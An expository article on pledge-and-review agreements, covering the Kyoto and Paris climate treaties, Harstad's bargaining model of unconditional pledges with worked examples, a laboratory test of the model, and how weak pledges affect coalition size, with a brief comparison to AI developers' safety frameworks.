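# Pledge-and-review agreements: how revisable safety commitments are set, raised and enforced

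## What a pledge-and-review agreement is

Pledge-and-review is a procedure for reaching and renewing an agreement among parties whom no higher authority can compel. Each party proposes only its own contribution to a shared goal. The parties examine the pledges together, then all pledge again on a set date. The best-known case is the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, for which nearly every country set its own target. The economist Bård Harstad developed much of the theory. The companies that build the most advanced AI systems now publish safety policies with a similar outward form.

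The procedure addresses problems in which each party pays for its own effort but everyone shares the benefit. A country pays for its own emissions cuts, for example, while everybody gets a more stable climate. Safety work in AI is partly similar, because the developer covers the cost of testing and delay, and people who never bought its product are also protected from accidents. Economists call such a benefit a public good, because nobody can withhold it from those who did not pay. Each party is therefore tempted to free-ride, which means providing little itself and enjoying what the others provide. If they all do this, they all end up with too little.

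### A two-country example

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose how much pollution to abate. Each unit is worth 1 to each country, whichever one abates it. Abating *q* units costs a country *q*²/2, so one unit costs 0.5 and two units cost 2. A country acting only in its own interest stops at one unit, because any further abatement would cost it more than it gains. The pair together gains 2 from each unit, so their combined payoff is highest when each abates two units. The table gives the net payoffs, A's first.

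| | B abates 1 | B abates 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A abates 1** | 1.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 1 |
| **A abates 2** | 1, 2.5 | 2, 2 |

If B abates one unit, A gets 1.5 by also abating one and 1 by abating two. If B abates two, A gets 2 by matching and 2.5 by abating one. A is better off abating one unit either way, and so is B. One unit each is therefore an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no party gains by departing alone. It is also the default outcome, which is what the parties would do without an agreement. The climate literature calls this "business as usual". Each country gets 1.5, although each would get 2 if both abated two units.

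The gap widens as the number of parties grows. In *Negotiating Effective Institutions Against Climate Change*, Gollier and Tirole note that a country with 1% of the world's population bears the whole cost of a green policy but receives about 1% of the benefit. They also borrow an example with 100 identical countries. Abating a ton of carbon dioxide costs $50 and prevents $100 of damage worldwide, but only $1 of that damage would have fallen on the country that pays.

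A country's default is what it would do without the agreement, and it can include some effort. In the example, each country abates one unit for its own sake, so a pledge to abate one unit would look like a commitment but add nothing. A pledge matters to the extent that it goes beyond the default. This can be hard to measure because nobody can observe the world without the agreement, and even well-informed people can misjudge it. Before the Paris Agreement, China pledged that its emissions would peak by 2030. Keohane and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Paris*, thought this an easy target because many observers believed emissions had already peaked in 2014, but Chinese emissions later rose again.

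### Bargaining over a package

The obvious remedy is for A to promise to abate two units if B does the same. Economists usually model such a deal with the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. The solution is the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over the default. If both countries abate two units, each gains 0.5 and the product is 0.25. If both abate one and a half units, each gains 0.375 and the product is about 0.14. Because the product is zero when either party gains nothing, the solution never gives A a large gain while leaving B with none.

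In the two-party example in Harstad (2022), *A theory of pledge-and-review bargaining*, country A's gain over the default is *x*<sub>B</sub> − *x*<sub>A</sub>²/2, where *x* is the extra units of effort a country takes on. A's own extra effort is only a cost to A in this formula, but A will bear it in return for B's. In a package deal, A can insist on this exchange because a negotiator proposes the whole outcome at once, and one concession stands only if the other does.

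Pledge-and-review removes this link. Each country names its own number, and neither number is conditional on the other, so one would expect the numbers to be lower. How much that matters depends on how quickly the burden grows with each further step. The example is mildly encouraging. At one and a half units each, the countries make half the extra effort and get three quarters of the extra gain, because the first steps beyond the default are the least burdensome. Modest pledges can be worth having, provided that they actually go beyond the default.

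### The working parts

A full round of pledge-and-review has six parts, and each raises a question of its own.

1. Each party announces its own pledge. How far beyond the default will it go when nobody else's contribution depends on the answer, and does the freedom to choose a low number bring in parties who would otherwise stay out?
2. The parties, or experts on their behalf, review the pledges together. Can they compare them at all, if one party promises a cut in emissions and another a policy?
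3. The parties accept the set of pledges or object to it. In Harstad's model everyone must accept, and a single refusal sends all of them back to pledge again after a costly delay. Is the fear of that delay strong enough to pull pledges upward?
4. The pledges then stay fixed for a commitment period. A short period lets the parties respond to new technology, but a party that expects to bargain again soon may invest less. What length strikes the balance?
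5. At the end of the period everyone makes a new pledge. Many agreements add a ratchet, a rule or expectation that each pledge be at least as demanding as the last. Does the ratchet raise effort over time, or does it teach parties to start low?
6. Some parties fall short. What do they lose by it, and does it matter whether they broke a pledge in force or replaced it with a weaker one through the permitted procedure?

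### From Kyoto to Paris

The two main climate treaties of the past thirty years differ on nearly all of these points. Both grew out of the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). According to the UNFCCC's *Text of the Kyoto Protocol*, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Community. The targets averaged a 5% cut from 1990 levels over the five years from 2008 to 2012. Governments bargained over these targets as a package. The United States accepted a 7% cut, much more than it had wanted, in exchange for concessions from others. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad, 2020) therefore treats the Nash bargaining solution as a fair approximation of what happened at Kyoto.

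Kyoto's targets were legally binding, but only on countries that stayed in the treaty. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when it faced the prospect of buying permits to cover its excess emissions, at a cost that one estimate put at $14 billion. Developing countries, several of which were growing fast, had no obligation to cut emissions. According to Gollier and Tirole, Kyoto's participants at first accounted for more than 65% of world emissions, but by 2012 the treaty covered less than 15%.

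Negotiators first tried pledge and review at Copenhagen in 2009, where many countries arrived with their own pledges. The parties to the UNFCCC had never agreed on a voting rule, so any decision needed consensus. A small group led by Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela objected, and the conference could not adopt the resulting accord. Keohane and Oppenheimer point out that none of the objectors was a major emitter. Milkoreit writes in *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change* that the negotiating community forcefully rejected the idea, yet six years later it made pledge and review the basis of the Paris Agreement. She attributes much of this change to American domestic politics, which limited the terms the United States could accept.

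By the time the Paris conference ended in December 2015, 187 countries had submitted intended contributions, in whatever format and detail they preferred. The treaty turned this practice into a cycle. The central duties stand in Article 4 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, and their wording repays attention:

- Under Article 4.2 every government "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" a series of national contributions "that it intends to achieve."
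- Under Article 4.3 each new contribution "will represent a progression" beyond the current one and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition."
- Under Article 4.9 each party "shall communicate a nationally determined contribution every five years."

The Paris Agreement uses "shall", the language of legal obligation, for the procedure. A government must have a contribution, publish it and renew it. It must also pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" that contribution, but it has no legal duty to achieve it. The ratchet in Article 4.3 uses the softer "will", and each party judges its own highest possible ambition. A party may adjust its contribution at any time with a view to raising its ambition (Article 4.11), but the treaty has no matching clause for lowering it.

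Technical experts review each country's progress reports within a framework that must be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive" (Article 13). Every five years from 2023, the parties hold a global stocktake of their collective progress, which is supposed to inform the next pledges (Article 14). The agreement also has a compliance committee, which must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive" (Article 15).

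The treaty differs from the model it inspired in how pledges are approved. Harstad's parties must approve the whole set of pledges before any takes effect. Governments did adopt the Paris text by consensus in 2015, but Article 4 has no such step for later rounds. When a government submits a new contribution, the secretariat records it in a public registry, and no other government has to agree. Results that depend on the threat of a veto therefore fit the original agreement better than the five-yearly renewals.

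### Whether the method is good enough

Before the Paris conference, Gollier and Tirole called pledge-and-review "an inadequate response to climate change." They gave four reasons. First, pledges in different forms are nearly impossible to compare, so some countries will pay for expensive cuts while others leave cheap ones undone, and all of them have reason to exaggerate their efforts. Second, the pledges are voluntary, so free riding will prevail, as it would under an income tax in which each household decides what it owes. Third, nothing commits a government to its pledge, so inventors cannot count on future demand for clean technology and will do less research. Fourth, a country that expects a serious negotiation later has reason to stay dependent on carbon now, because a reluctant country can demand more compensation for joining. In their view, a weak agreement can therefore do harm by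 prolonging the wait for a strong one.

These are good arguments, but the authors were comparing pledge-and-review with a uniform world price on carbon, backed by financial and trade penalties for countries that stayed out or cheated. They did not want to go back to Kyoto, which they called a failure doomed by its own architecture. Other economists took a similar line. The papers in the symposium *International Climate Negotiations* all rejected a patchwork of voluntary action, and three of them also rejected Kyoto-style bargaining over national emission quantities. Pledge-and-review looks poor next to a carbon price with real penalties, but no such price was on offer in 2015.

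Defenders of pledge-and-review argue that it draws in more countries. In a 2018 summary, also titled *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, Harstad acknowledges that the method produces less ambitious cuts but says its main benefit is a larger coalition, because a country that can choose a modest target has less reason to stay out. Kyoto's first period had targets for 37 countries, while the Paris Agreement had pledges from 195 by Harstad's count in 2020. Defenders also argue that a government that sets its own target can choose one that voters and industries at home will accept, so it is less likely to meet the opposition that kept the United States out of Kyoto.

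However, near-universal participation is weaker evidence that countries will act than it seems. Keohane and Oppenheimer argue that nearly every country submitted a pledge because the agreement required little and submitting nothing would have been embarrassing. Some of the first pledges were ambitious, while others resembled business as usual. Keohane and Oppenheimer judged Russia's to be neither ambitious nor specific.

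They took a position between the critics and the defenders. They could imagine high-level equilibria, in which the large emerging economies make substantial cuts and the rich countries bear real costs to bring this about. They could also imagine low-level equilibria, in which both groups carry on much as before while the agreement protects their reputations. The treaty text permits either. They thought the outcome would depend on pressure inside the major countries and on whether there was enough transparency for outsiders to see who was reneging. They were not hopeful about transparency, and wrote that Article 13 "elevates vagueness to an art form." Falkner (2016), in *The Paris Agreement*, similarly argues that the ratchet can work only if it mobilises international and domestic pressure.

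This seems the most defensible reading of the Paris design. The critics are right that the procedure doesn't force any pledge above the default, but the stricter procedure had ended up covering only a small share of world emissions. Whether the pledges rise from round to round is an empirical question.

### The same form in AI

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it applies when they appear. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. These frameworks resemble national climate contributions in that each company writes its own, in its own terms, and replaces it from time to time. The default outcome here is the testing and security that a developer would pay for anyway to protect its customers and its reputation. But much of the joint review is missing. The companies have no common renewal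 date and no stocktake at which they go through one another's policies together, and a competitor that finds a framework too weak has no formal way to object.

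## How parties decide what to pledge

A party whose pledge is unconditional has a strong incentive to pledge little, yet governments sometimes pledge to do more than they would have done anyway. Harstad offered an explanation in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2023 that requires neither generosity nor an outside enforcer. The other parties can refuse the whole set of pledges, a refusal delays the agreement for everyone, and no party knows how much delay the others will tolerate. Each party therefore pledges more than it would like, to lower the risk of a refusal.

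### The game, move by move

In the two-country example, as before, *x* is a country's extra effort beyond its default, and A's gain is *U*<sub>A</sub> = *x*<sub>B</sub> − *x*<sub>A</sub>²/2. The countries' combined gain is highest when each pledges 1 and gains 0.5.

A round of Harstad's game goes as follows.

1. All parties announce their own *x* at the same time.
2. Everyone sees the pledges. Everyone then learns how impatient each party is on this occasion, which depends on events since the pledges went in.
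3. Each party accepts or rejects the whole set. If all accept, the game ends and each party receives the gain that the pledges imply. If even one rejects, they all wait and then start again from the first move.

Before the Paris conference, governments faced a common deadline and could revise their pledges until then. Simultaneous pledging is therefore closer to what happened than pledging in a fixed order, although governments did not all pledge at the same moment. The timing of the second move is also realistic, since months can pass between a pledge and the final vote. During that time, a negotiator may face bad press, a more urgent problem at home or a real chance of losing office, any of which can change how much a delay hurts them.

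Suppose B expects to get a package worth *U*<sub>B</sub> in the next round if it rejects today's. Waiting reduces the value of that package to B by a fraction *θ*<sub>B</sub>*ρ*Δ, where *ρ* is B's average impatience (its discount rate), Δ is the length of the wait, and *θ*<sub>B</sub> is the shock, which averages 1. If the shock is 2, B loses twice as much as usual by waiting, and if it is 0, B loses nothing. B rejects today's package when it is worth less than the expected one by more than the loss from waiting.

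### Why pledges collapse when everyone knows everyone's patience

Without the shock, *θ* is always 1. Suppose both countries expect pledges of 0.5, which give each a gain of 0.375, and a delay reduces that gain by 4%, or 0.015. If A pledges 0.49 instead, B loses 0.01. B would lose more by waiting, so it accepts, and A gains about 0.005. B can do the same to A. Pledges of 0.49 are no more stable, because once both countries expect them, each can safely pledge a little less, and this stops only when pledges reach zero.

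Harstad proves the general version as Theorem 0, which states that without uncertainty, no stationary equilibrium leaves every party strictly better off than the default. In a stationary equilibrium, the parties behave the same way in every round, whatever happened in earlier ones. Some equilibria do exist in which the parties gain nothing. If both countries pledge 2, for example, each gains 2 − 2²/2 = 0. A country that gains nothing from the agreement loses nothing by waiting, so B will reject any cut by A, and the pledges hold. But both countries would be making twice the efficient extra effort and end up no better off than under the default.

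The critics are right to worry about free riding in this version of the game, even though every party has a veto. A veto does not deter small cuts if using it always leaves a party worse off than accepting the cut.

### Where the weight on others comes from

With the shock back in the model, A writes its pledge without knowing how patient B will be at the time of the vote. If *θ*<sub>B</sub> turns out to be close to zero, B will reject even a tiny cut, so any cut carries some risk of rejection. Suppose both countries expect pledges of *x*, and A considers pledging *x* − *ε* instead, where *ε* is very small.

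- **What A saves.** Its cost falls from *x*²/2 to (*x* − *ε*)²/2, a saving of about *xε*.
- **How likely B is to reject.** The cut costs B *ε*, so B rejects if *θ*<sub>B</sub> is below *ε*/(*ρ*Δ*U*). The probability of this is about *f*(0) · *ε*/(*ρ*Δ*U*), where *f*(0) is the probability density of B's shock at zero. Roughly, it measures how likely B is to be almost indifferent to delay.
- **What a rejection costs A.** A has to wait as well, which costs it *E*(*θ*<sub>A</sub> | *θ*<sub>B</sub> = 0) · *ρ*Δ*U* on average. The first factor is A's expected shock on the occasions when B does not mind waiting.

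Multiplying the chance that B rejects by A's loss if B does gives *f*(0) · *E*(*θ*<sub>A</sub> | *θ*<sub>B</sub> = 0) · *ε*. The terms for impatience, the length of the delay and the size of the gain all cancel. A longer delay makes B less likely to reject but increases A's loss if B does, and the two effects offset each other exactly.

The remaining factor is *w* = *f*(0) · *E*(*θ*<sub>A</sub> | *θ*<sub>B</sub> = 0). A saves *xε* and risks *wε*, so it will slightly reduce any pledge above *w*. The most it will pledge in a stationary equilibrium is therefore *x* = *w*.

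This *w* is the weight on others. A country that maximised its own gain plus *w* times the other country's gain would also choose *x* = *w*, because each unit of its effort is worth 1 to the other. In the general model, each pledge maximises a Nash product in which the other parties' gains have the exponent *w* instead of 1. Each party in the model cares only about its own gain, but *International Climate Action* (Harstad 2023) explains that *w* can still be positive because a party may worry that the agreement will fail unless its contribution is acceptable.

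Suppose the shocks are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The density is 1/2 across that range, and A's expected shock is 1 whatever happens to B, so *w* = 1/2. Each country pledges 0.5 and gains 0.375.

This holds in the earlier example, where pledges are 0.5 and the average delay cost is 0.015. If A cuts its pledge by 0.003, B rejects when its shock is below 0.2, which has a 10% chance. A's expected loss is therefore 0.0015, about the same as its saving, so A has nothing to gain. If the countries had instead expected pledges of 0.8, the same cut would have saved A about 0.0024 for the same expected loss. A would have made the cut, so pledges of 0.8 cannot last.

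The table gives the symmetric outcome for different weights.

| Weight on others (*w*) | Each country's pledge | Each country's gain | Share of the efficient gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 75% |
| 1 (Nash bargaining solution) | 1 | 0.5 | 100% |

### From an upper limit to a prediction

So far *w* is only an upper limit, as Harstad's Theorem 2 states. Lower pledges can also be stable. If both countries expect 0.3, A has no reason to cut its pledge, because a cut of 0.003 would save it 0.0009 and risk 0.0015. A has no reason to raise its pledge either, since B will accept 0.3 anyway. Any pair of equal pledges between 0 and 0.5 is stable in this sense, so the theory does not yet predict very much.

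Theorem 3 narrows this down by adding small mistakes, which game theorists call trembles. The pledge that everyone sees now differs slightly, and at random, from the one the party meant to make. Even the expected package therefore has some chance of rejection, which A can reduce by pledging more. At a pledge of 0.3, adding 0.003 lowers A's payoff by about 0.0009 but reduces its expected loss from delay by about 0.0015, so A keeps raising its pledge until it reaches *w*. As the trembles shrink to zero, the pledge stays at *w*, which is now the exact pledge and not just an upper limit.

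This step is easier to doubt than the derivation of the ceiling because it uses mistakes too small to matter otherwise to select one equilibrium from many. Harstad also reaches the same result in other ways. One lets a party occasionally prefer a slightly later agreement, so again no package is certain to pass. Another applies only to the two-country example. If *w* is below about 0.73, pledges of *w* leave both countries better off than any other stationary equilibrium, so they might settle there. However, Theorems 2 and 3 give conditions that an equilibrium must meet but do not guarantee that one exists. Harstad proves existence for the two-party example with uniform shocks.

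### What raises and lowers the pledges

Uncertainty raises pledges, which is unusual because in most bargaining models uncertainty does harm. A party that doesn't know how easily the others could tolerate delay has to pledge more as a margin of safety. Harstad concludes that business partners who don't know each other well may contribute more than old acquaintances. By the same logic, he argues, ministers who each set their own budget but share the tax bill overspend more when they know one another well.

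More uncertainty is not enough by itself, however, because the formula contains only the density at zero, which reflects how likely a party is to hardly mind waiting. If the shocks are independent, symmetric and concentrated around their average, *w* cannot exceed 1/2. Such a shock lies between 0 and 2, and its density is lowest at the two ends, so a density above 1/2 at zero would make the total probability exceed one. The uniform case is therefore the most favourable of this kind. If the density instead rises linearly from zero at *θ* = 0 to a peak at *θ* = 1 and then falls, *f*(0) is zero and so is the weight. Most negotiators probably have an ordinary level of impatience and depart from it only moderately, so a pledge of half the efficient size looks more like an optimistic benchmark than a typical result.

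**Correlated shocks lower pledges.** B is most likely to reject when it does not mind waiting. If A tends not to mind waiting then either, it has little to fear from a rejection. In the uniform case, if A's expected shock is only 1/2 when B's is zero, *w* drops from 1/2 to 1/4, and so do the pledges. A worldwide recession could have this effect by making every government content to put off a climate deal at the same time.

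**A party that is more impatient than the others pledges more.** When parties differ in average impatience, the formula for A's weight on B has an additional factor *ρ*<sub>A</sub>/*ρ*<sub>B</sub>. Suppose A is on average twice as impatient as B, with independent uniform shocks. Solving the two conditions together gives a pledge of about 0.57 for A and 0.44 for B. A gains about 0.27 and B about 0.48, compared with 0.375 each when they are equally patient, so the more patient party does better, as in ordinary bargaining.

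**Pledges also rise with the number of parties.** The weight that A puts on any one other party does not depend on how many others there are, but each additional party is one more that might reject. In the example with *n* identical countries, each pledges (*n* − 1)*w*. Ten countries with *w* = 1/2 would pledge 4.5 each, while the efficient pledge would be 9. They would still get three quarters of the possible gain. This result assumes a fixed membership. Harstad shows in a companion paper that a low *w* also changes how many countries join.

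Harstad thinks these results make climate talks a fairly good setting for pledge-and-review, because there are many parties, they differ greatly, and the talks move so slowly that nobody can forecast who will object at the end. But the parties' differences help only if the shocks are unrelated.

### Why the outcome is still inefficient

If both countries raised their pledges from 0.5 to 0.6, each would gain 0.42 instead of 0.375, but neither can bring this about. If A alone raises its pledge, it loses 0.055 and gets nothing in return, and the procedure gives it no way to offer the increase in exchange for one by B.

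The problem is that the weights differ from pledge to pledge. A's pledge gives full weight to A's gain and weight *w* to B's, while B's pledge does the reverse. The Nash bargaining solution applies one set of weights to every part of the deal, even when some parties have more bargaining power than others, so no change could make everyone better off. Under pledge-and-review, if every *w* is below 1, raising all the pledges together would always make everyone better off.

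In John Nash's demand game of 1953, each player demands a payoff. Players receive what they demanded if the demands are compatible, and nothing if the total is too large. Harstad shows that this game is a limiting case of his own model, and that identical players in it reach the Nash bargaining solution however small *w* is. Self-interest is enough to produce this result because asking for slightly too much destroys the whole deal. A public good such as a stable climate usually has no such threshold, so a country that does slightly less makes the outcome only slightly worse.

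### How much depends on the assumptions

The restriction to stationary equilibria rules out many outcomes. Without it, Harstad proves a folk theorem (his Theorem 1): if the wait between rounds is short enough, any outcome that leaves every party strictly better off than the default can be an equilibrium. For example, both countries could pledge the efficient amount, on the understanding that a country that cuts its pledge will get a worse package in the next round while the other loses only time. They could also settle on 0.1 each. This is close to the range of high-level and low-level equilibria that Keohane and Oppenheimer imagined for Paris.

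Harstad gives several reasons for setting these equilibria aside. Parties may prefer to renegotiate rather than carry out a punishment, elaborate strategies are hard to coordinate, and countries replace their chief negotiators so often that new ones may not know what happened earlier. The last reason is not very convincing for climate talks, because past pledges are public and officials can read the files. It seems best to treat *w* as a measure of what parties can achieve without a shared understanding about punishing those who pledge too little. The same ceiling appears if the talks have a fixed end date and a known fallback, provided the equilibrium is unique and the deadline is far enough away.

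The model also assumes that each round's shocks are independent of the last round's, which seems unlikely for governments. One that owes its majority to coal-mining regions will be happy to delay a climate agreement this year and probably next year too. If shocks lasted, parties might reject a package because they expected better pledges later. If they could also hide how patient they are, they might reject a decent package just to appear patient. Harstad leaves out both lasting shocks and hidden patience. As a result, no party rejects a package in his basic equilibrium, so a failure like Copenhagen cannot happen in it. He can produce delays by allowing clearly negative shocks, where a government would rather sign later because it has more urgent business, and he reports that the main results then barely change.

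In an appendix, Harstad gets similar results when parties are unsure how long the others expect a delay to last, or how much the others value the agreement, rather than how patient the others are. He also shows that pledges can stay above the default even without uncertainty if they come in steps. Suppose that pledges must be multiples of 0.1 and a delay still reduces the gain by 4%. B would lose 0.1 from the smallest possible cut but at most 0.02 from waiting, so it rejects every cut. Each pledge level from 0.1 to 1 is then stable, including the efficient one. If the steps are only 0.01, equal pledges above about 0.29 are no longer stable.

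In practice, parties may choose their pledges in steps. In the list of first Paris pledges that Harstad compiled, the European Union and Norway promised cuts of 40%, Canada and New Zealand 30%, and Switzerland 50%. A country that pledges in round numbers cannot lower its pledge by half a percentage point without drawing attention. But parties using steps could still settle on many different levels, so steps do not explain why they would choose a high one.

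Unanimity is the assumption that matters most, because a single party's veto keeps *w* above zero. Harstad leaves other voting rules to future research, but his derivation suggests what would happen if it took two rejections to block a package. For a small cut to a pledge, the chance that any one party rejects is proportional to the size of the cut. If the shocks are independent, the chance that two parties both reject is proportional to the square of that size. For example, if each has a 10% chance of rejecting, both reject only 1% of the time. Halving the cut therefore halves the saving but quarters the risk. Small enough cuts would again be worth the risk, and the pledges would slide back towards the default, much as they do under certainty.

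*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) presents a model in which the veto causes delay. Three or more parties divide a fixed sum. Before each round, every party can announce that it will reject anything below some minimum share, and the announcement binds it with a certain probability. One randomly chosen party then proposes the entire division. Under unanimity, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful delay, and the delay gets worse as the number of parties grows. If the rule requires one vote fewer than unanimity, all the delay disappears, because a party that asks for too much can be left out of the deal.

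These results are compatible because parties use the veto for different purposes. A party dividing a fixed sum uses it to demand more for itself, while a party in Harstad's game uses it to guard against others giving too little. Climate conferences involve both kinds of dispute, because governments also argue over who pays for what. A consensus rule could therefore raise pledges and still delay the agreement. It also matters who holds the veto, since Harstad's game requires consent only from parties that contribute, while the UN consensus rule lets any member state block an agreement.

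### A test in the laboratory

In *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, Lippert and Tremewan (2021) tested a simplified version of the game at the University of Auckland. They ran 16 sessions with 310 participants. Each participant played 20 rounds, with a partner randomly drawn from the same group of ten each time, and was paid for one round picked at random. Both players started each round with 12 units of experimental money and could contribute any even number of them to a common pot. Every unit contributed returned 0.75 to each player. A player therefore lost 0.25 on each unit they contributed, but if both contributed everything, each ended up with 18 units, compared with 12 if both contributed nothing.

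One group of participants played this basic game with no vote. The others made pledges, saw their partner's pledge and then voted. If both accepted, the contributions went ahead. If either rejected, each player received a fallback payment instead of a new round of pledging. Lippert and Tremewan varied this fallback in three ways:

- In the fixed treatment it was always 12.
- In the certainty treatment it was 6 or 18 with equal chance for each player, and both players learned the amounts before pledging.
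- In the uncertainty treatment the amounts were again 6 or 18, but the players learned them only after pledging.

A player with a fallback of 18 corresponds to a party in Harstad's model that turns out to be unexpectedly patient. Self-interested players should pledge everything in the uncertainty treatment, because someone who might end up with 6 badly needs to satisfy a partner who might have 18. They should pledge almost nothing in the fixed treatment, where the prediction is above zero only because pledges come in steps of 2.

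| Treatment | Predicted average pledge | Actual average pledge | Pairs that agreed | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | 0 | – | – | 2.6 |
| Fixed fallback | 0 to 2 | 7.6 | 70% | 5.5 |
| Certainty | 2 to 5.5 | 5.7 | 53% | 3.5 |
| Uncertainty | 12 | 6.2 | 46% | 3.3 |

The average contributions count rejected pledges as zero. All three versions with a vote left players about 10% better off than the game without one, which more than doubled their gain over the 12 units they would have had with no cooperation. The uncertainty treatment was expected to work best, but its pledges were about half the predicted level and fell over the 20 rounds. Contributions were highest in the fixed treatment, which had no uncertainty, and they did not decline.

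Average payoffs did not differ significantly among the three voting treatments, even though contributions did. Players with a fallback of 18 often voted down pledges that a player with a fallback of 12 would have accepted, and then collected their 18. Sensible refusals therefore partly explain the lower contributions in the certainty and uncertainty treatments. The clearest test of uncertainty compares these two treatments, which differ only in when players learned the amounts. Average pledges were 5.7 and 6.2, a difference that was not statistically significant and was far smaller than the theory requires.

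Harstad cites the experiment as confirmation that *w* is positive even without his exact assumptions about uncertainty. The experiment supports the claim that the procedure can raise contributions above the default, but it is weak evidence for his explanation of why, because pledges were high in the one voting treatment where players had nothing to be uncertain about. It also could not test the formula for *w*, because a rejection ended the round and players never had to compare the current package with a later one.

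Lippert and Tremewan attribute the results to conditional cooperators, people who are willing to contribute if others do. In an ordinary public goods game, such people start out generous, meet partners who give little and gradually stop contributing. A vote lets them pledge a high amount without risk, because they can reject the package if their partner pledges little. The pledges are unconditional, but the vote makes the actual contributions partly conditional on one another.

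A generous player also loses little by rejecting a stingy partner. If one player pledges all 12 units and the other pledges 6, a rejection in the fixed treatment costs the generous player 1.5 and the other player 7.5. Across the three voting treatments, 90% of votes maximised the voter's own payoff. In another 5.9%, the voter gave up some money to make the partner worse off. Such votes are rare, but the prospect of one can still discourage low pledges.

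The same explanation helps account for the disappointing result under uncertainty. A player who learned that their fallback was 6 had little reason to reject anything, so the threat to walk away from a partner who pledged little was often not credible. Players with a fallback of 18 were also surprisingly kind to partners with 6, voting for the partner's benefit and against their own in 19% of cases, compared with 9% when the amounts were known before the pledges. Lippert and Tremewan suggest that players accepted uncertainty as an excuse for a low pledge, which weakened the reason to make a high one. Given how people voted, the best pledge in the fixed treatment earned 25% more than pledging nothing, but only 10% more in the uncertainty treatment.

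## Why weaker pledges can bring in more parties

A country that dislikes the terms of a treaty can stay out and still benefit from what the members achieve. Harstad's bargaining game leaves out this choice because all its parties are already taking part. In a companion article in the *Economic Journal* (2023), Harstad lets countries first decide whether to join and then bargain. Weak pledges look much better in this version, but only up to a point.

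### With a fixed membership, weak pledges only do harm

The article describes a long-running climate problem in which countries cut emissions and also invest in clean energy. A member's gain over the default nevertheless reduces to a short formula:

*U*<sub>i</sub> = *α* × (sum of the other members' pledges) − *βx*<sub>i</sub>²/2

Here *α* is the value to a member of one unit of extra effort by another country, and *β* measures how steeply the member's own costs rise. Both equal 1 in the two-country example. The full formula also includes gains from later rounds, but these scale every payoff by the same factor, so they do not affect the comparisons below.

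With *n* members who each give the others weight *w*, the pledge of (*n* − 1)*w* from the bargaining game becomes

*x* = *w*(*n* − 1)*α*/*β*

and each member gains (*n* − 1)²*w*(1 − *w*/2) in units of *α*²/*β*. Measuring pledges in units of *α*/*β* turns both into plain numbers. With five members and *w* = 1, for example, each pledges 4 and gains 8. At *w* = 1/2 each pledges 2 and gains 6, and at *w* = 1/4 each pledges 1 and gains 3.5.

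Harstad's Proposition 1 gives the general result that, if the membership is fixed, a lower *w* reduces contributions, investment and everyone's welfare. Critics of pledge-and-review make this argument, and it is correct within its assumptions.

### Who joins

Harstad models who joins using the standard approach in environmental economics. All countries decide at the same time whether to take part. Members then make their pledges, and outsiders stay with the default. A set of members is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

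Consider one of *n* members that is thinking of leaving. The remaining *n* − 1 would each lower their pledge to *w*(*n* − 2), since they would have one country fewer to take into account. The leaver would enjoy all of those pledges and pay nothing, so it would gain (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)*w*. It stays if

(*n* − 1)²*w*(1 − *w*/2) ≥ (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)*w*.

Dividing both sides by (*n* − 1)*w* leaves (*n* − 1)(1 − *w*/2) ≥ *n* − 2, which rearranges to

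*n* ≤ 1 + 2/*w*.

Countries keep joining as long as this condition would still hold after they join, so membership settles at the largest whole number that satisfies it (Proposition 2).

Under the Nash bargaining solution, where *w* = 1, the agreement can have at most three members, however many countries there are. Three members each pledge 2 and gain 2, while an outsider gains 6. If a fourth country joined, all four would each pledge 3 and gain 4.5, so the fourth country stays out because 4.5 is less than the 6 it gains as an outsider.

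Economists call this the small-coalition paradox. It arises because the bargain is ambitious. Members set their pledges to reflect the benefits to the whole group, so each new member raises everyone's pledge, and costs rise with the square of the pledge. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, describes the same process in terms of a carbon price. As a group grows, its agreed price moves further from the price any member would choose alone, which makes leaving more tempting. His stable groups have two or three members. (In the formula above, the third member is indifferent between staying and leaving, so the stable size depends on how one breaks the tie.) In his example, ten identical countries form five pairs, and the average carbon price is a fifth of the efficient price, compared with a tenth if no countries cooperate.

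A lower *w* relaxes the limit. The table shows the outcome when there are more than nine countries in the world.

| Weight on others (*w*) | Members | Each member's pledge | Total pledged | Gain per member | Gain per outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 1/4 | 9 | 2 | 18 | 14 | 18 |

The pledge is the same in every row. A country will join as long as membership requires a pledge of no more than 2, and when the weight is lower, more members are needed to raise the pledge to that level. A weak procedure therefore leads more countries to make the same effort, which reverses Proposition 1. Harstad suggests that this may be why the rich countries' first Paris pledges were substantial even though the procedure required so little of them.

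In a world of ten identical countries, efficient pledges would produce a total gain of 405. The three-member agreement produces 48, counting the outsiders, and the nine-member agreement produces 144. Weak pledges therefore triple the gain, but nearly two thirds of the possible gain remains unrealized. Outsiders also do better than members in every row.

### Earlier accounts of modest treaties

The trade-off between breadth and depth was known long before the Paris Agreement. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) concluded from each of two models that treaties can do little when many countries share a resource. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarises his prediction as either many signatories who promise very little or a few who promise a lot. In *Consensus Treaties* (2002), Barrett argued that countries will often do better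 with a broad treaty that sets the best target everyone will accept.

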